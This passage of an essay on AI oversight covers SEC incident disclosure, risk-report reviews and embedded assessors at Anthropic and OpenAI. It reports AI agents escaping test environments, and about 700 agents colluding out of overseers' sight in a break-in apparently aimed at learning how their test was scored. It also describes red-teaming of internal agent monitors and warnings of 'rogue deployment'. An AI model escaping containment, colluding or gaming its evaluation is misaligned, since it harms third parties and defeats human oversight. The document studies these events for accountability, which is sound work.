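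Protecting false or careless statements would be harder to defend. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that companies disclosed more about cyber incidents and cryptocurrency after the authorities brought cases.

### An incident filing for AI

Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council want the SEC to add an AI incident item to Form 8-K. Companies would report events that had a meaningful effect on their business, such as a model mispricing loans or a sudden loss of access to another company's model. They also propose a section in the annual report on how the company tests its AI, who is responsible for it and which outside suppliers it depends on. The list of suppliers could help outsiders spot shared causes of failure, such as the contractor behind the 2026 testing incidents.

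One study collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Of those with enough text to classify, 67% were positive in tone and 18% negative. A small OpenAI model classified them, so the percentages are approximate. The positive tone shows that investors could not rely on these filings for bad news about AI. It does not prove that companies were hiding problems, because many of the filings announce contracts.

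The SEC's existing cyber item would probably not cover the kind of incident that caused the most concern in 2026, in which a developer's agent breaks into someone else's network. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the reporting company's own information systems or the data on them, so the victim might have to file a report, but the developer apparently would not.

An invented example shows what the new item could add. Halden, a publicly traded AI developer, uses an agent internally to test software. The agent escapes from its test environment and copies staff records from a payroll company.

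| Date in 2027 | What happens | What outsiders learn under existing rules | What they learn with an AI incident item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent copies the records | Nothing | Nothing |
| 22 March | Halden discovers the break-in | Nothing | Nothing |
| 29 March | A large customer suspends its contract, and Halden decides that the incident is material | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 April | The 8-K is due | Nothing | That an agent entered another company's network, when it happened, and that a contract is at risk |
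| 10 May | The quarterly report is due | Perhaps that a customer has left | The financial effect and any new findings |

Under the new item, investors would learn about the break-in 38 days before the quarterly report. The item would not shorten the 21 days before Halden noticed the break-in. The filing might also omit whether the agent had escaped before, or how many other runs Halden had checked. Outsiders would need both facts to judge the chance of another incident.

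The rule's main weakness is that the company judges whether an incident is material. If the customer had kept its contract, Halden might have decided the incident didn't matter to investors and filed nothing, even though the payroll company's staff would have suffered the same harm. The mining rule avoids this because an inspector's order triggers the filing, whether or not the company thinks the order is important. For AI, the trigger could be any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system. This would produce some trivial filings, but outsiders would no longer depend on the developer's opinion of what mattered.

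The item would also apply only to companies that report to the SEC, so it would not yet cover OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues therefore want to tighten the rules that let large companies stay private. Under those rules, an investment fund with many backers can count as a single shareholder.

A filing made quickly might help attackers, especially if the developer has not yet fixed the weakness. The SEC's 2011 cyber guidance addressed a similar concern by not requiring companies to describe their weaknesses in enough detail to guide an attacker. Halden could similarly report its agent's escape without explaining how it happened.

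### A standard report for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers the tests developers run before anything goes wrong, starting with tests for chemical and biological dangers. It asks a developer to explain which threat a test addresses, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model's score compares with people's scores, and how the results led to the developer's conclusion.

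This would help readers with several problems in current system cards. For example, they could see whether the testers had let a model sit idle during a long biology task, and whether the developer had decided in advance what score would count as dangerous. Omissions would also be more informative, because readers would notice a blank entry under a standard heading.

A developer could still complete every entry and reach the wrong conclusion, or choose easy tests and describe them fully. The developer would also have to leave out some details, because publishing the questions in a biological weapons test could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. A description of the questions, with one or two harmless examples, would be enough for most readers.

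A disclosure standard for one kind of danger may also lead developers to neglect others. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that compared model cards with recorded AI incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. A better format for reporting biological tests would not fill that gap, and developers might spend even less time on fraud if readers judged them mainly on the biological section.

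## What outside verification adds

A developer could follow every disclosure rule and still publish a mistaken or selective account. An assessor with access to the developer's models, records or staff may be able to find the mistake. Nearly all such assessments so far have concerned third-party risk.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests. An assessor needs the 100 requests and the model's answers to confirm that figure. The assessor can't find out whether the developer ran other tests and didn't report them just by using the model. That takes a record of every test, which the developer would have to hand over or let someone search for. The assessor also needs the model itself, and time to try it, to learn how it handles requests the developer never thought of, since the records may not cover them.

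### Four ways to check a developer

| Form | Who usually chooses the assessor | What the assessor sees | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer | A version of the model, usually over a remote connection | Varies; some assessors take no fee but use the model free | A summary by the assessor, or a passage in the developer's system card |
| Review of a risk report | The developer | The report, often without redactions, and some supporting evidence | As above | The assessor's opinion of the report, with redactions |
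| Audit against a standard | The company, in most industries | Records, systems and staff, so far as the standard requires | The company, in most industries | A conclusion; the board or a regulator may get the full version |
| Embedded assessment | The developer | Internal systems, documents and staff | Varies; some assessors take no fee | Anything from nothing to a detailed report |

The most familiar form of outside verification is testing before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. It said it reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. Testers may also have too little time. METR said it had tested o3 in a hurry and would expect higher scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner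 says it had relatively little time to test*.

A reviewer of a risk report starts from the developer's argument and checks whether the evidence supports it. This takes less work than building a case from scratch, but the developer has already chosen the questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

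Auditors take their questions from a written standard. Brundage and colleagues want them to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the company as a whole. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

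Embedded assessors work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out four options for what the public learns afterwards: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The first two options would add almost nothing to an outsider's judgement, since a statement that an assessment took place would not reveal whether its findings were damning.

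### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed more of these documents than anyone else, and its opinion of them has varied. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR reviewed a February version and then a March version, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version.

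METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The conclusion could still be true, and METR did not claim that the risk was high. Anthropic raised its own rating from very low to low in August, but METR's criticism may not have caused the change, because Anthropic also had newer models by then.

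The August report is the best example so far of an outside reader finding what the public version left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

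Anthropic's public wording was accurate, so an assessor who only checked whether it was true would have passed it. The difference mattered because the company's early warning threshold depended on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. A very sceptical reader might have guessed how close Anthropic was to the threshold, but would not have known about the company's own doubts.

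### Twice as fast

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its much larger *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work, with fifteen interviews.

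METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

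Outsiders could not have made this estimate because it depended on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but he thinks the internal models made that argument untenable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible for the acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

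The finding changed some well-informed people's minds. thezvi reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that many observers now expect very powerful AI sooner. The finding came two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. An investor could have taken it as good news about growth, and a safety regulator as a warning that there was less time to prepare.

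Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

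That defence is stronger than an appeal to trade secrets, since a race among developers would increase the risk to third parties. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the withheld material would have helped a competitor.

### Testing the monitors

Embedded work began on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR's *Updates* list a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities.

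A reader of Anthropic's documents could have learned that the company monitored its agents, and a reviewer could have confirmed it. Only someone who attacked the monitoring could show that it had unknown holes. Such testing also helps the company, which can fix the holes before an agent finds them. But two exercises each found something in three weeks, which suggests that there was more to find, and neither covered all of a company's defences.

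For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing. The four companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, but METR cautioned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

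METR published that conclusion on 19 May, less than eight weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR didn't say when or where an incident would occur, but it warned of the right kind of danger, and it based the warning on models that outsiders could not see.

### The independent account of the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. To METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

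OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, so readers did not depend on the outside investigators for the basic facts. But only the investigators, who did not work for the company, gave readers a second opinion on the agents' reasoning and co-operation. The agents' reasoning matters for predicting the next incident, because agents trying only to get an answer key might stop once the answers are better protected, while those trying to learn how they are scored could have a reason to interfere with almost any test.

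The outsiders examined only the week of the break-in, so their report has a good deal about what the agents did but little about why OpenAI missed the earlier warning signs. Readers still depend on the company's own account for those reasons, which probably matter more than the agents' actions when judging the developer rather than the model.

Charnock and colleagues also describe limits on the investigators' work. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A six-day visit under these conditions can show that something happened more reliably than it can rule out other events.

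In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees, on whom such investigations depend, from showing an assessor anything the company has not approved.

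### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He wanted them to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI too. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

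Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. This arrangement comes fairly close to the promise. It is too early to say how well it works, because METR's November assessment began earlier and was separate.

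Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

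| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Regular access only to approved employees |
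| Transluce | OpenAI | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects could be valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that spent four months inside OpenAI studying how models behave in training, tests and internal use. But the projects fall short of what Altman promised. The research group Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week project, due to start in early December, is "not comparable" to employee-level access. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

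Critics quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why those negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised much more.

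OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A pilot is a sensible way to start, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. The November terms will look like a first step if that assessment brings much broader access, and like a retreat if it does not.

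The White House accord sets a lower standard. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its pilots support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. Both companies can reasonably claim to have begun carrying out their commitments. Elon Musk of xAI, another signatory, has expressed general support for embedded assessments, but that is much weaker than naming an assessor and publishing the terms.

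### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

In every case so far, the developer has decided which assessors to admit. Credit ratings show what can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

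Letting a company choose its assessor can distort results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that three agencies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a serious flaw, independently of one another. A company with such a flaw has a 20% chance of a clean report if it is assigned one agency at random, but a 49% chance if it can consult all three and publish only the most favorable opinion.

METR is less exposed to this pressure than the agencies were. It does not accept payment for its assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and it recently raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources. It published an unfavourable review of Anthropic in May and was still invited back. But developers give it free use of their models and, more importantly, the access it needs to do the work. An assessor could become cautious to protect that access, even without being paid.

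Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails as a check for other reasons too. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it had to meet the rules that apply to accountants. Both facts are weaknesses, but the critical findings on Anthropic's risk reports count against the stronger claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all.

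Commercial ties can be harder to see. thezvi notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire turned the company down. An assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, as the United States has for accountants. These measures would help with favouritism but do less about shared mistakes. Such mistakes also contributed to the ratings failure, since the agencies had underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Assessors who trained alongside developers' safety staff may likewise share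 their assumptions.

### Six people and a narrow job

There are few qualified assessors, and one of them, METR, has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This makes the companies easier to compare, but a mistake in METR's methods could affect outside judgement of all four. It also makes METR a target. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive. A developer can fairly cite such risks when it limits what information an assessor may take off its premises.

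Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, he said, and a small team that reads everything an employee can read will spend most of its time keeping up. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the access the best news he had seen all week. Krell is right about coverage, and a small team can't give much assurance about the areas it never reached. It can still find serious problems, as the one-person exercise in March showed.

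Readers can easily miss this limit, because "independently assessed" sounds like approval of the whole company. Transluce could conclude that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without examining how the company protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. The report would lapse when those conditions change, so a developer that replaces its main model every few months would often need new assessments.

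### Who decides what gets published

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. How much this control matters depends on whether readers can tell when the companies have used it.

Suppose a reader puts the chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem at 20%, and an assessor would find such a problem 60% of the time. If the assessor can publish whatever it finds, a clean report lowers the chance to 9%. If the developer can quietly remove half of all bad findings, a clean report lowers it only to 15%. If the developer can remove all of them, the chance stays at 20%.

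Assessors have therefore tried to secure the right to describe the restrictions they work under. METR can disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted information, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which would let readers know that information is missing without revealing what it is.

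The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to make up for. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so if a similar model performed badly in Transluce's tests, the public would not see the results. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them but belongs to the organisation being assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.
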